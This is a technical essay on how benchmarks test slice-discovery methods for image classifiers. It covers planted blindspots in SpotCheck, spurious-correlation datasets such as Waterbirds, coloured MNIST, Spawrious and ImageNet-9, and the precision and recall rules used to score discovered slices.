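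Even the most extreme treatment, mislabelling whole groups of images, does not reliably plant the intended failures in a classifier trained on photographs. When Plumb and colleagues did this with COCO images, they had to discard 25 of 90 test cases because the classifier had not learned every intended failure.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that the images in a naturally occurring blindspot are unlikely to have all been mislabeled during training. They mislabeled every image anyway because the alternatives often failed to create the intended blindspots, which would distort the results. If the classifier had learned only two of three planted failures, a method that correctly returned those two would be penalized for missing a third that did not exist.

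They also argue that a method that does badly on synthetic images will do badly on real ones, but that a good result on synthetic images need not carry over. SpotCheck would then be a minimum standard. Their own experiments raise some doubt about this, because Domino did worse than another method, Spotlight, on the synthetic images but better on the COCO photographs. This seems to be partly because Domino uses CLIP, which may represent photographs better than coloured shapes. A developer who rejected Domino because of its SpotCheck score might have rejected the better method for photographs.

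The practical defence also does not address the causes of natural failures. SpotCheck relies on an extreme form of bad labels, the least common of the three causes in Eyuboglu and colleagues' survey. Leaving a group out of training is the most severe form of rarity, but it never worked as a way to plant failures. Plumb and colleagues do not report trying to plant a misleading correlation.

The cause could matter because many methods use the classifier's own features. To give the opposite answer on one small group, a network has to distinguish that group from very similar images, so its features are likely to keep the group separate and make it easier to find. Plumb and colleagues saw signs of this in ten test cases where their own method had merged several blindspots. In eight, a person could easily tell the blindspots apart on a two-dimensional map of the network's features.

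A network with a natural failure may not make such a clear distinction. Plumb and colleagues drew similar maps for classifiers trained on ordinary photographs and saw many failures that earlier researchers had reported. But photos of frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster, and a known weakness on tiger cats not shown in close-up did not appear.

SpotCheck may also favour methods that trace errors back to the training data, such as the one Wang and colleagues tested on SpotCheck and one other benchmark. They define a coherent slice as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason". In SpotCheck, the errors in a blindspot have an obvious common source, the mislabelled training images. Wang and colleagues also want to find failures on types of patients absent from the training data, and those errors can't be traced to a similar set of images.

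Natural failures can also be much milder. Plumb and colleagues examined an ImageNet classifier that, according to earlier research, relied on people's hands to recognise a fish called a tench. They collected 40 new photos each of tench held by people, in nets and underwater. The classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people and 39 in nets, so the absence of a person was not the main problem. It did worst on tench underwater, but still recognised 35.

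## Datasets with a planted spurious attribute: Waterbirds, coloured MNIST, Spawrious and ImageNet-9

SpotCheck plants failures by assigning wrong labels. Researchers who study robustness more often use a misleading correlation, as in Domino's correlation slices. They pick a spurious attribute, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, such as the water behind a duck. The examples that break this correlation form the minority group.

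These datasets do not come with a discovery task. To create one, a researcher first trains a classifier to minimise average error, ignoring the groups, and then measures its accuracy on each group to confirm that it fails where expected. As in the other benchmarks, the researcher hides the group labels from the discovery method and uses them only for scoring.

Waterbirds is the only one of the four datasets that Zhang and colleagues or Konforti and colleagues use to score slice discovery. The other three need more adaptation.

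A method that scores well on one of these datasets may score poorly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best training methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully. They studied methods that repair classifiers, but scores for slice discovery methods could be inconsistent in the same way.

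### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a dataset that marks each bird's outline, and pasting them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

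In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. Konforti and colleagues list the resulting counts:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would correctly label 95% of these 4,795 images. Every bird went through the same cutting and pasting, so rough edges alone do not identify the minority groups.

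Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network that had been pretrained on other images. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. It classified every training image correctly, so it had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

They report the lowest group accuracy but do not name the group in their main results. It is most likely waterbirds on land. Both the background and the class frequencies bias a model towards predicting "landbird" for these images, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds, which suggests that the background is only part of the reason for the failure.

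Lynch and colleagues also consider Waterbirds too easy, because a training method that uses the group labels reaches 90.5% accuracy on the worst group. This matters less for slice discovery, which only needs the ordinary classifier to fail.

### How the validation set changes the test

Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on land and half on water in the validation and test sets, instead of keeping the 95% pairing. This gives them enough rare examples to measure accuracy on every group. To report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares of the training set.

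The balanced sets make slice discovery easier. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Among 1,000 waterbirds split equally between the backgrounds, it makes 200 errors on land and 25 on water. If a method simply returned the misclassified waterbirds, 89% of them would belong to the planted slice, even though the method used no information about the background.

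Konforti and colleagues resampled the validation set to match the skewed training set. Their version has 3,696 images, of which 44 are waterbirds on land and 775 are waterbirds on water. The same classifier would make about 18 errors on the first group and 39 on the second, so the same list would have a precision of only about 31%. Discovery scores on Waterbirds are therefore hard to compare unless papers say which validation set they used.

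They describe the resampling inconsistently. In the main text, they say they drew the new validation set from the training set, but in the appendix they say they merged the original validation and test sets and sampled from those. The counts support the appendix, since the training set still has all 4,795 images.

They resampled partly to stop information about the planted slices from influencing the choice of model. But they also added the four background types to the concepts their classifier learns to predict, so training uses labels for the planted attribute. Although the discovery method never receives a list of waterbirds on land, it works with a classifier that has explicitly learned to predict the background. A developer who did not already suspect that the background was causing errors might not have labelled it.

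### When a minority group is not an error slice

Whether a minority group in the data is also an error slice depends on the classifier. Sagawa and colleagues' results show this because they trained several classifiers on the same images. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which uses group labels to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest. They also tried to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly, either by strongly penalising large weights or by making only one pass through the data.

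| Training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

After one pass through the training data, the ordinary classifier is nearly always wrong on its worst group. With Group DRO, worst-group accuracy is only about 7 points below the average, which would fail Domino's ten-point check. The training set still contains the same 56 waterbirds on land, with the same group labels. Counting that group as a planted slice for the Group DRO model would penalise a slice discovery method for correctly leaving it out, as with the glasses-only group in the necktie example.

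Even among the ordinary classifiers, worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 60.0%. Readers can therefore infer little about the severity of the failure from the choice of dataset alone, so papers that use Waterbirds for discovery should report their own classifier's accuracy on each group.

Landbirds on water are a doubtful error slice. Konforti and colleagues count them as a planted slice but report that about 80% of them are classified correctly. If accuracy on an error slice must be more than ten points below accuracy on all other images, landbirds on water qualify only if accuracy on the other images exceeds 90%. At 80% accuracy, the 155 landbirds on water in the study's validation set would produce about 31 errors, while the 2,722 landbirds on land would produce about 27 at an error rate of only 1%.

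Background also does not fully explain which landbirds their classifier gets wrong. One slice their method returned contained landbirds that the classifier had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. In the dataset, about 94% of medium-sized birds are waterbirds, as are nearly all medium-sized birds on lakes. The classifier seems to have mistaken these landbirds for waterbirds because of the lake and their apparent size together. "Landbirds on water" is therefore too broad a description of the failure, since it includes many birds that the classifier gets right.

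### Coloured MNIST and its deliberate label noise

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, coloured the digits red or green and asked a classifier to say whether a digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9). They built each example in three steps:

1. They gave the digit its true label, low or high.
2. They flipped that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
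3. They chose the colour from the final label, with red for high and green for low, and then swapped the colour with a probability of 20% in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the dataset, reports 30,000 images in each training set and 10,000 in the test set.

The flipped labels make colour a better predictor than digit shape in the training sets. A classifier that read every digit perfectly would match the final label 75% of the time, while one that used only colour would match it 85% of the time across the two training sets. Training that only minimises average error therefore pushes a network towards colour, even though a classifier that used only colour would match the label 10% of the time in the test set.

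The 7s in the two training sets combined illustrate how the noise affects slice discovery. The shares follow from the probabilities above.

| Colour of the 7 | Final label | Share | Classifier that uses colour | Classifier that uses the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High | 63.75% | Right | Right |
| Green | High | 11.25% | Wrong | Right |
| Red | Low | 3.75% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Green | Low | 21.25% | Right | Wrong |

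The minority group consists of green 7s labelled high and red 7s labelled low, 15% of the total. A classifier that uses only colour makes all its errors on this group. A classifier that uses only the digit is right on 75% of both the minority group and everything else, so there is no error slice to find even though the minority group exists.

A trained network may fall somewhere between the two. If it uses the digit on a random quarter of the images and colour on the rest, about 30% of its errors lie outside the minority group. These errors are all on images, such as green 7s labelled low, where the network classified the digit correctly but the label is wrong. A discovery method that grouped them into a slice would find a real problem in the data, but the scorer would count the slice as a mistake.

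The label noise also makes the minority group harder to recognise by eye. A quarter of the group consists of red 7s labelled "low", which look the same as the most common kind of 7. One could instead define the group by appearance, as all green 7s. But the classifier that uses only colour is right on about two thirds of green 7s, because most of them carry the false label "low", and a quarter of the classifier's errors would be on red 7s, outside the group. With either definition, someone looking through the images would find some errors that neither the colour nor the digit explains.

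The original test set is no better for testing slice discovery. Colour disagrees with the label in 90% of its images, so the supposed minority group is nearly the whole set, and a classifier that relies on colour gets almost every image wrong. A discovery test needs held-out images in which colour matches the label as often as it does in the training data.

Removing the label noise would fix the false labels but could also remove the failure. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version in which the digit determines the label. The builder gives each image a random colour, then keeps or discards it with a probability that depends on whether colour and label agree. If the builder keeps 10% of mismatched images and 90% of matched ones, colour agrees with the label in about 90% of the remaining images. Every mismatched image then looks unusual, such as a green 7. But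 a network can now reach perfect accuracy from the digit alone, and colour no longer predicts the label better than the digit does, so the researcher has to measure whether the network still fails on the mismatched images.

With more classes, the researcher also has to decide how finely to divide the failures. A ten-class version in which each digit has its own usual colour would have 10 matching pairs of digit and colour and 90 mismatched pairs. The researcher could treat the mismatched pairs as one slice, as ten slices grouped by digit or by colour, or as 90 slices.

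MNIST-Sum, a coloured-digit dataset that Konforti and colleagues built for slice discovery, avoids both the noise and the large number of pairs. Each image shows two digits from 0 to 3 side by side, and the classifier predicts their sum. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the images of two 1s red and cut the number of images of two 2s from the usual 250 to 25. The planted slices are the 25 uncoloured pairs of 1s and the 25 pairs of 2s, out of 3,775 validation images.

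Even this small dataset contained a failure that nobody had planted. The classifier often read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so gave 5 as the sum of two 3s. The slice is coherent and a developer could use it, but it matches neither planted slice.

### Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious to have more realistic backgrounds than coloured MNIST and harder classes than Waterbirds. A classifier has to tell bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis apart on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They generated the images from text descriptions with Stable Diffusion v1.4, then captioned them with another model and kept only those whose captions contained important words such as "dog". The dataset's two versions contain 152,064 images in total, with 3,168 for each combination of breed and background in each version.

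Each version has three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background. In one training set, 97% of a breed's images show that background, and in the other 87% do. The remaining images of all four breeds share a neutral background. In the test set, every breed appears on a background that it did not have in training. With one exception, corgis at the medium level, that background was the usual one for another breed. The hard level uses beach as the neutral background and pairs the others as follows:

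| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test | Breed usually on that background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. At the hard level, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beach and snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountain and desert. The background narrows the answer to two breeds, so the classifier must also use the dog's appearance. The test swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds.

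Lynch and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that had already learned from ImageNet. On new images that followed the training pattern, accuracy was 98–99%. On the swapped backgrounds it was much lower:

| Network | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

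The pattern of errors suggests that the background caused them. At the hard one-to-one level of Spawrious, the most common error was classifying a dachshund as a labrador. The test dachshunds stood in snow, where the training set had mostly shown labradors. Waterbirds cannot be used to find this kind of evidence because it has only two classes, so there is only one possible wrong label for each image.

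Spawrious needs a new validation set before it can test slice discovery, because its original test set contains only conflicting pairs and a method needs ordinary images to compare them with. A researcher could mix 500 conflicting images from the hard one-to-one level with 9,500 ordinary images that follow the training pattern. If the ResNet-18 were right on 98.5% of the ordinary images, it would make about 140 errors on them and about 170 on the conflicting ones, so the method would have to separate two sets of errors of similar size.

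The conflicting pairs at this level are also suitable for scoring because any two of them differ in both breed and background. This satisfies the rule that Plumb and colleagues used in SpotCheck to rule out equally accurate alternative answers. The many-to-many version breaks that rule because its conflicting images include bulldogs on mountains and bulldogs in deserts, which a method could reasonably merge.

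Dogs on the neutral background, beach, are also rare, at 3% and 13% of the two training sets, but this does not make them an error slice. Beach is equally common for all four breeds, so it does not favour a wrong one. If the two training sets are the same size, the beach images make up 8% of the data. With an overall accuracy of 98–99%, accuracy on these images must then be at least 75%, even if every error falls in this group, and it may be much higher.

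A caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm its breed or background, so some images that passed the filter may be mislabelled. High accuracy in the one-to-one version is weak evidence that the breeds are correct, because the background alone nearly determines the label. The many-to-many version offers better evidence. Each background is equally common for two breeds across its two training sets, so a classifier could not reach 98–99% accuracy without detecting a consistent difference between the dogs.

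Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well an ordinary classifier did and offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. The order does not hold for every network, since the ResNet-50 did better on the hard many-to-many level than on the medium one. Each level therefore needs its own check with the classifier under test. Each conflicting pair also needs one, because accuracy may drop more for some breeds than for others.

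### ImageNet-9

The correlation between background and class in ImageNet-9 comes from the original photographs and was not planted. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Photographs tend to show fish in water and insects on plants, so the background helps predict the class. Xiao and colleagues measured how much classifiers use the background by moving the objects onto other backgrounds.

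The base dataset has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. The team separated objects from backgrounds with GrabCut, an algorithm that finds the outline of an object, and made three sets of recombined images:

- **Mixed-Same** puts the object on a background from another image of the same class.
- **Mixed-Rand** uses a background from a random class.
- **Mixed-Next** uses a background from the next class in a fixed order, so every image of a given class gets a background from the same wrong class.

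Mixed-Same controls for the damage caused by cutting and pasting. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.2% on the original photographs to 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Most of the drop therefore occurred while the background still matched the class. Comparing the original photographs directly with Mixed-Rand would attribute about 20 points to misleading backgrounds, when the controlled difference is 6.

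The gap was larger for networks trained only on the nine classes. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 14.3 points. Across the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6–14 points after training on ImageNet and 13–22 points after training on the nine classes. They found that neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger size explained much of the difference between the two training sets.

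These gaps slightly understate the effect of a wrong background. If each of the nine classes is equally likely to supply the background in Mixed-Rand, one image in nine still gets a matching one. With a correction for this, the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes does about 16 points worse on mismatched images than on matched ones, and the one trained on ImageNet does about 7 points worse. With a ten-point margin, the mismatched images are an error slice for the first network but not the second.

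Training can also remove the weakness. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the correct object. As with group DRO on Waterbirds, the mismatched images could still be labelled, but they would no longer be a group on which the network fails.

### Why a swapped background does not define a slice

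If a classifier recognises an ImageNet-9 fish on a background from a fish image but labels it an insect on a background from an insect image, that is good evidence that the background caused the mistake. Waterbirds doesn't provide this evidence for individual images, because each bird appears on only one background. But slice discovery also requires a rule for which other images belong in the same slice as the fish.

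ImageNet-9 has 72 mismatched combinations of object class and background class. A method could group the errors by background, as in "other objects on insect backgrounds", or by object, as in "fish on the wrong background". These groups overlap, and both descriptions could be accurate. A single slice of all mismatched images would cover about 89% of Mixed-Rand, which is too broad to help a developer much. The images whose predictions changed after a background swap would not necessarily form a coherent slice either.

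Two backgrounds from the same class can affect a classifier very differently. Xiao and colleagues placed objects from other classes on insect backgrounds and tested a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes. The network classified 52% of the objects as insects on the most misleading background, but far fewer on most of the others. The useful slice may therefore be a particular kind of insect scene, for which ImageNet-9 has no label.

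For each object, they also searched for a background that would make the classifier name the background's class instead, and they found one for 87.5% of the objects. This shows how vulnerable the classifier is, but it is little evidence of how common such failures are, because the search may pick objects and backgrounds that hardly ever occur together.

Mixed-Next could be used to build a workable discovery test because any two of its nine fixed combinations differ in both object and background, which satisfies SpotCheck's rule. A researcher could add a small number of Mixed-Next images to a larger set from Mixed-Same and check which of the nine combinations the classifier fails on. Those combinations would be the planted slices. The ordinary images should come from Mixed-Same because, among untouched photographs, a method could find the planted images by their rough edges.

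Xiao and colleagues removed images on which GrabCut failed to run, but they removed bad outlines by hand only from the test set, so anyone who trained a classifier on the recombined images would use noisier data than the test set contains. They also kept only photographs with a single marked object, which leaves out crowded scenes.

In the versions of ImageNet-9 that show only backgrounds, the size of the removed area is a clue to the class. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds reached about 23% accuracy on these images, compared with 11% for guessing. Lynch and colleagues also object to plain or missing backgrounds, because classifiers are ordinarily used on complex scenes.

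Plain backgrounds can serve as a control. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on a black background, a white background or random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. If a classifier recognises a fish on all three but not on an insect background, the fish itself was probably recognisable. If it also fails on all three, the outline or the object may have caused the failure, and a scorer would have little reason to count the image as a background failure.

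## Scoring a discovered slice: precision, recall and matching

After confirming that the classifier fails on the planted slice, a researcher scores a slice discovery method by comparing the sets of images it returns with the planted slice. Precision is the share of a returned slice that belongs to the planted slice. Recall is the share of the planted slice that the returned slice contains. Methods usually return several unnamed slices, so the researcher also needs a rule for matching returned slices to planted ones. Papers combine precision, recall and matching differently, so the same output can pass under one scoring rule and fail under another.

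### Precision and the best match

Eyuboglu and colleagues define success by precision alone. For every planted slice S_i, at least one slicing function ψ_j must satisfy

P(S_i = 1 | ψ_j(X, Y) = 1) > β.

The left-hand side is the probability that an example belongs to the planted slice, given that the slicing function picked it. The definition doesn't specify a value for the threshold β or a minimum size for the returned slice, so a function that picked one planted image and nothing else would pass at any threshold below 1.

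In their experiments they used precision-at-k, which needs a ranking. Each slicing function gives every test image a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image belongs to the slice. If D_j is a returned slice and top_k(D_j) is the set of k images with the highest numbers, then

P@k(S_i, D_j) = |S_i ∩ top_k(D_j)| / k,

where the numerator counts the images in both sets. The researcher computes this for every returned slice, keeps the highest value for each planted slice, and averages over the m planted slices:

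score = (1/m) Σ_i max_j P@k(S_i, D_j).

The usual k is 10. Zhang and colleagues use a smaller k for slices with fewer than ten images, because these slices could not otherwise reach a perfect score.

This score is looser than the definition because it depends only on the first ten images. A slice of 500 images in which only the first ten are planted scores 1.0, although its overall precision is 2%.

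Precision-at-10 is also coarse, since each comparison has only 11 possible values. If the top ten were drawn at random from a slice in which 60% of examples belong to the planted group, the score would typically differ from 0.6 by about 0.15. Errors of that size largely cancel out over hundreds of settings, but not on Waterbirds, which has two planted slices, so its score moves in steps of 0.05.

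The same returned slice can be the best match for two planted slices. If a method merges two planted slices and the top ten images in the returned slice include five from each, its precision is 0.5 for both. The average is also 0.5, even though the method has not separated the two failures.

### What the first ten images leave out

Suppose the planted slice is "people wearing glasses" and contains 100 test images, 60 of which show men. A method that returns only those 60 images has a precision-at-10 of 1.0 and a recall of 0.6. A method that returns only ten of them has the same precision-at-10, but its recall is 0.1.

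Plumb and colleagues point to apparent examples in a figure from *Domino*. The planted slices were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people, but the images Domino returned showed men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. A developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier had a gender bias. The figure shows only the top three or four images of each slice, so the full slices may have been broader, but a developer who looked only at those images would still be misled.

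Average precision is one way to take the rest of the ranking into account. Yu and colleagues, who report it for dcbench, describe it only as a calculation from precision-at-k at different values of k. The standard formula, for a planted slice with n images, is

AP = (1/n) Σ P@k, summed over every rank k at which a planted image appears.

To get an average precision of 1.0, a method has to rank all the planted images above everything else. Suppose a method ranks 1,000 images, 50 of them planted. Ten planted images take the first ten places, and the other 40 are spread evenly through the remaining 990. Precision-at-10 is 1.0, precision-at-25 is 0.4 and average precision is about 0.26.

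Yu and colleagues' results show a similar gap. On noisy-label slices, Domino had a precision-at-10 of 51.7% and a precision-at-25 of 50.0%, but an average precision of 31.3%. Precision hardly changed between 10 and 25 images because most of the loss came further down the ranking. The four methods they compared ranked in the same order under all three measures for every type of slice, but the choice of measure did affect how complete the slices seemed.

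### How extra slices raise the score

Keeping only the best match gives a method one chance per returned slice. Even a method that returned random images would sometimes put several planted ones in a slice's top ten, and its best score would tend to rise as it returned more slices.

The size of this effect follows from the binomial distribution. If a planted slice makes up a share p of the data, the number of planted images in a random top ten has an average of 10p. The chance that the best of J independent slices contains more than x of them is 1 − F(x)^J, where F(x) is the chance that a single slice contains x or fewer. Adding up these chances for x from 0 to 9 and dividing by ten gives the average best match:

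| Planted share of the data | One random slice | Five | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

For a 10% slice, a method with no skill would therefore more than triple its score by returning 25 slices instead of one. For a 1% slice, its score would rise tenfold.

The number of slices varies in practice. Domino fits 25 slices internally and returns those in which predictions and labels differ most, while the hay case in dcbench allows five. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, which returned 102 slices, with HiBug2, which combines descriptive tags and returned 3,666. If the slices were random and independent and the planted share were 10%, the average best match would be about 0.39 for 102 slices and 0.54 for 3,666. Slices built from overlapping tags are not independent, so the advantage of returning more would be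 smaller. Extra slices don't explain why Zhang and colleagues' method did better, with a precision-at-10 of 0.73 against 0.63 for HiBug2, because it returned fewer.

The table also shows why scores for common slices need a chance baseline. On dcbench's correlation slices, Yu and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 26% to 47% for the four methods. If the planted slice made up a fifth of the data, the best of five random slices would average 35%. Whether the reported scores beat chance depends on how common the planted slices were and how many slices each method could return.

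Giving every method the same number of slices removes the unfair advantage of returning more, but the scores are still inflated. A researcher can estimate the inflation by shuffling the images among the returned slices and scoring them again.

### Recall and unions in SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues score whole slices, and they require both precision and recall. Their first measure, blindspot precision, is

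BP(D_j, S_i) = |D_j ∩ S_i| / |D_j|.

A returned slice belongs to a blindspot if its precision, the fraction of its images that come from that blindspot, is at least a threshold λ_p. For SpotCheck, λ_p was set at 0.8 rather than at chance level, because a slice can beat chance for a rare group and still consist mostly of unrelated images. For example, slices returned by GEORGE, an earlier method, on Waterbirds and CelebA contained as few as one planted image in seven.

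The simplest recall for a single slice is

BR_naive(D_j, S_i) = |D_j ∩ S_i| / |S_i|.

Plumb and colleagues relax this so that several returned slices can cover a blindspot together. Let U_i be the union of all returned slices that belong to S_i, which means every image that appears in at least one of them. Blindspot recall is then

BR(S_i) = |U_i ∩ S_i| / |S_i|.

The method covers the blindspot if this recall reaches a second threshold, λ_r, also set to 0.8. The rationale is that someone who saw one slice of zebras with people and another of zebras without people could work out that the classifier struggles with zebras.

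Two summary scores follow, for m blindspots and K returned slices:

- **Discovery rate** = (number of blindspots with BR ≥ λ_r) / m
- **False discovery rate** = (number of returned slices with BP < λ_p for every blindspot) / K

Suppose there is one planted slice with 50 images, and a method returns three slices that don't overlap:

| Returned slice | Images | Planted images | Precision | Share of the 50 planted images |
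|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slice A is precise enough, but its recall of 0.72 is below the threshold, so the discovery rate would be zero with A alone. Slice B also belongs to the planted slice. Together A and B contain 45 of the 50 planted images, a recall of 0.90, so the method covers the planted slice and the discovery rate is 1. Slice C does not match the planted slice, so one of the three slices is a false discovery and the false discovery rate is one third.

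Only slices that meet the precision threshold can join the union. If only seven of B's ten images were planted, its precision would be 0.70 and it would be excluded. Recall would fall back to 0.72 and the discovery rate to zero, even though A and B together would still contain 43 of the 50 planted images. The false discovery rate would double to two thirds, because B would count as false.

### Details that change the false discovery rate

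The figure of one third assumes that all three slices count, but Plumb and colleagues count slices from the top of the method's own ranking and stop once they reach its discovery rate. They let each method return up to ten slices for at most three blindspots, so counting every slice would inflate the false discovery rate. Here, that rate is zero if the method ranks A and B above C, and one third otherwise.

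They also leave test cases in which a method covers no blindspots out of the false discovery rate, because it is then unclear how many slices to count. This can make a weak method look better than it is. In their experiments, Barlow, which groups images with a decision tree, had an average discovery rate of only 0.43 but a false discovery rate of 0.03. The false discovery rate excludes the cases in which Barlow covered no blindspots, where all its slices may have been useless.

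A slice can count as a false discovery even when all its images come from real failures. If a slice consists of 30 images from each of two blindspots, its precision is 0.5 for both. At a precision threshold of 0.8, it matches neither and counts as false.

To separate this problem from others, Plumb and colleagues sort the images of each missed blindspot into four categories, using the first that applies:

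- **Not returned:** the image is in none of the returned slices.
- **Found:** the image is in a slice that belongs to the blindspot, but such slices don't cover enough of it.
- **Merged:** the image is in a slice that is at least 80% blindspot images, drawn from more than one blindspot.
- **Impure:** the image is only in slices with too many images from outside any blindspot.

Merging accounted for 33% to 57% of the images, depending on the method. A merged slice would be of some use to a developer, but it does not count toward the discovery rate.

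With lower thresholds, the same slice can count as a complete success. Plumb and colleagues set both thresholds at 0.5 for their harder tests on COCO photographs. The slice with 30 images from each blindspot would then belong to both. If those were all the images in the two blindspots, the discovery rate would be 1, compared with 0 at the 0.8 threshold. Exact ties are rare, but at 0.5 a slice that merges two blindspots and contains nothing else always belongs to the larger one. Discovery rates computed with different thresholds therefore aren't comparable.

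The union rule also depends on the limit of ten slices, because without it a method could score well without grouping any images. Suppose a classifier gets 30 blindspot images and ten other images wrong, and a method returns each of the 40 errors as its own slice. The 30 slices from the blindspot each have a precision of 1, and their union covers the blindspot completely. The discovery rate is 1 and the false discovery rate is at most 25%.

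### Matched group frequency is a form of precision

Konforti and colleagues use precision-at-10 and a second measure, matched ground-truth group frequency (MGF). They first find the returned slice D_α(i) with the highest precision-at-10 for each planted slice S_i. Then they compute

MGF = (1/m) Σ_i |D_α(i) ∩ S_i| / |D_α(i)|.

MGF measures precision, because its formula divides by the size of the returned slice. Their description in words, the proportion of samples from the planted slice within the matched slice, could be read as recall. MGF is the same as blindspot precision, applied to the best match without a threshold. In the worked example, slice A would have an MGF of 36/40, or 0.90, and a recall of 36/50, or 0.72.

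MGF adds information to precision-at-10 because it also covers images below the top ten. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on an ordinary Waterbirds classifier, precision-at-10 was 0.53 but MGF was only 0.05. About half of the top ten images in the matched slices came from the planted groups, but nearly all the images in the full slices came from outside them.

Comparing methods is harder because they don't all group the same images. CB-SLICE, the method from Konforti and colleagues, forms slices only from images that the classifier gets wrong, whereas Domino divides up all the images. Planted groups are more common among the errors, so even a random slice of errors would have a higher MGF than a random slice of the whole dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 5% of landbirds appear on water. If a validation set has the same share and the classifier is right on 80% of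 landbirds on water and 99% of those on land, landbirds on water make up about half of the misclassified landbirds. A high MGF for CB-SLICE may therefore come partly from discarding correctly classified images before grouping. Konforti and colleagues think this step probably explains its advantage in precision-at-10. Removing correctly classified images from every method's slices before scoring would show how much the grouping contributes.

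Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that MGF may favour many small slices over a few large ones. They defend this because a planted slice such as blond men may contain several separate failures, for instance on young men and on men with rosy cheeks. They reject completeness, a standard clustering measure that is highest when all members of a planted slice end up in one returned slice, because separating these failures would lower a method's score.

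That is a good reason not to use completeness, but it does not apply to recall over unions. If a method returned young blond men and rosy-cheeked blond men as two slices, both would count towards covering blond men. MGF would be the same if the method had returned only one of them, even though a developer would then have no evidence of the other failure.

### Whether recall is reliable

Zhang and colleagues object to recall more generally. People can describe the same failure at different levels of detail, so one planted slice may correspond to several returned slices, or several planted slices to one returned slice. Recall then depends heavily on the rule for matching planted slices to returned ones. They therefore use precision-at-k as their main score, as earlier work did.

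The worked example supports part of this objection. Recall is 0.72 for the best single slice and 0.90 for A and B combined. With a threshold of 0.8, the same output is therefore a complete failure under the first rule and a complete success under the second. Average precision has the same problem when applied to one returned slice at a time, because a method that split the planted images between two rankings could not get full credit from either.

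Plumb and colleagues had already proposed unions to handle splitting, and report that some methods needed them to do well on SpotCheck. Unions might matter for photographs too. Their necktie classifier represented cats wearing ties separately from other images of ties without people, so a method would probably return the cats as a separate slice.

Unions do not help when a method merges two blindspots. Plumb and colleagues build their test cases without pairs of blindspots that a method could reasonably describe as one, so a merged slice in SpotCheck is a real mistake. Waterbirds, CelebA and most other photographic datasets have no such rule, so a scorer might penalise a sensible broader description.

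Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies to precision. A returned slice that merges two planted ones equally has a precision of about 0.5 for each, even if the broader description is sensible. Precision-at-k avoids penalizing splitting, though not merging, because it gives full credit for any one piece of a planted slice. This also means it can't show whether the other pieces are missing.

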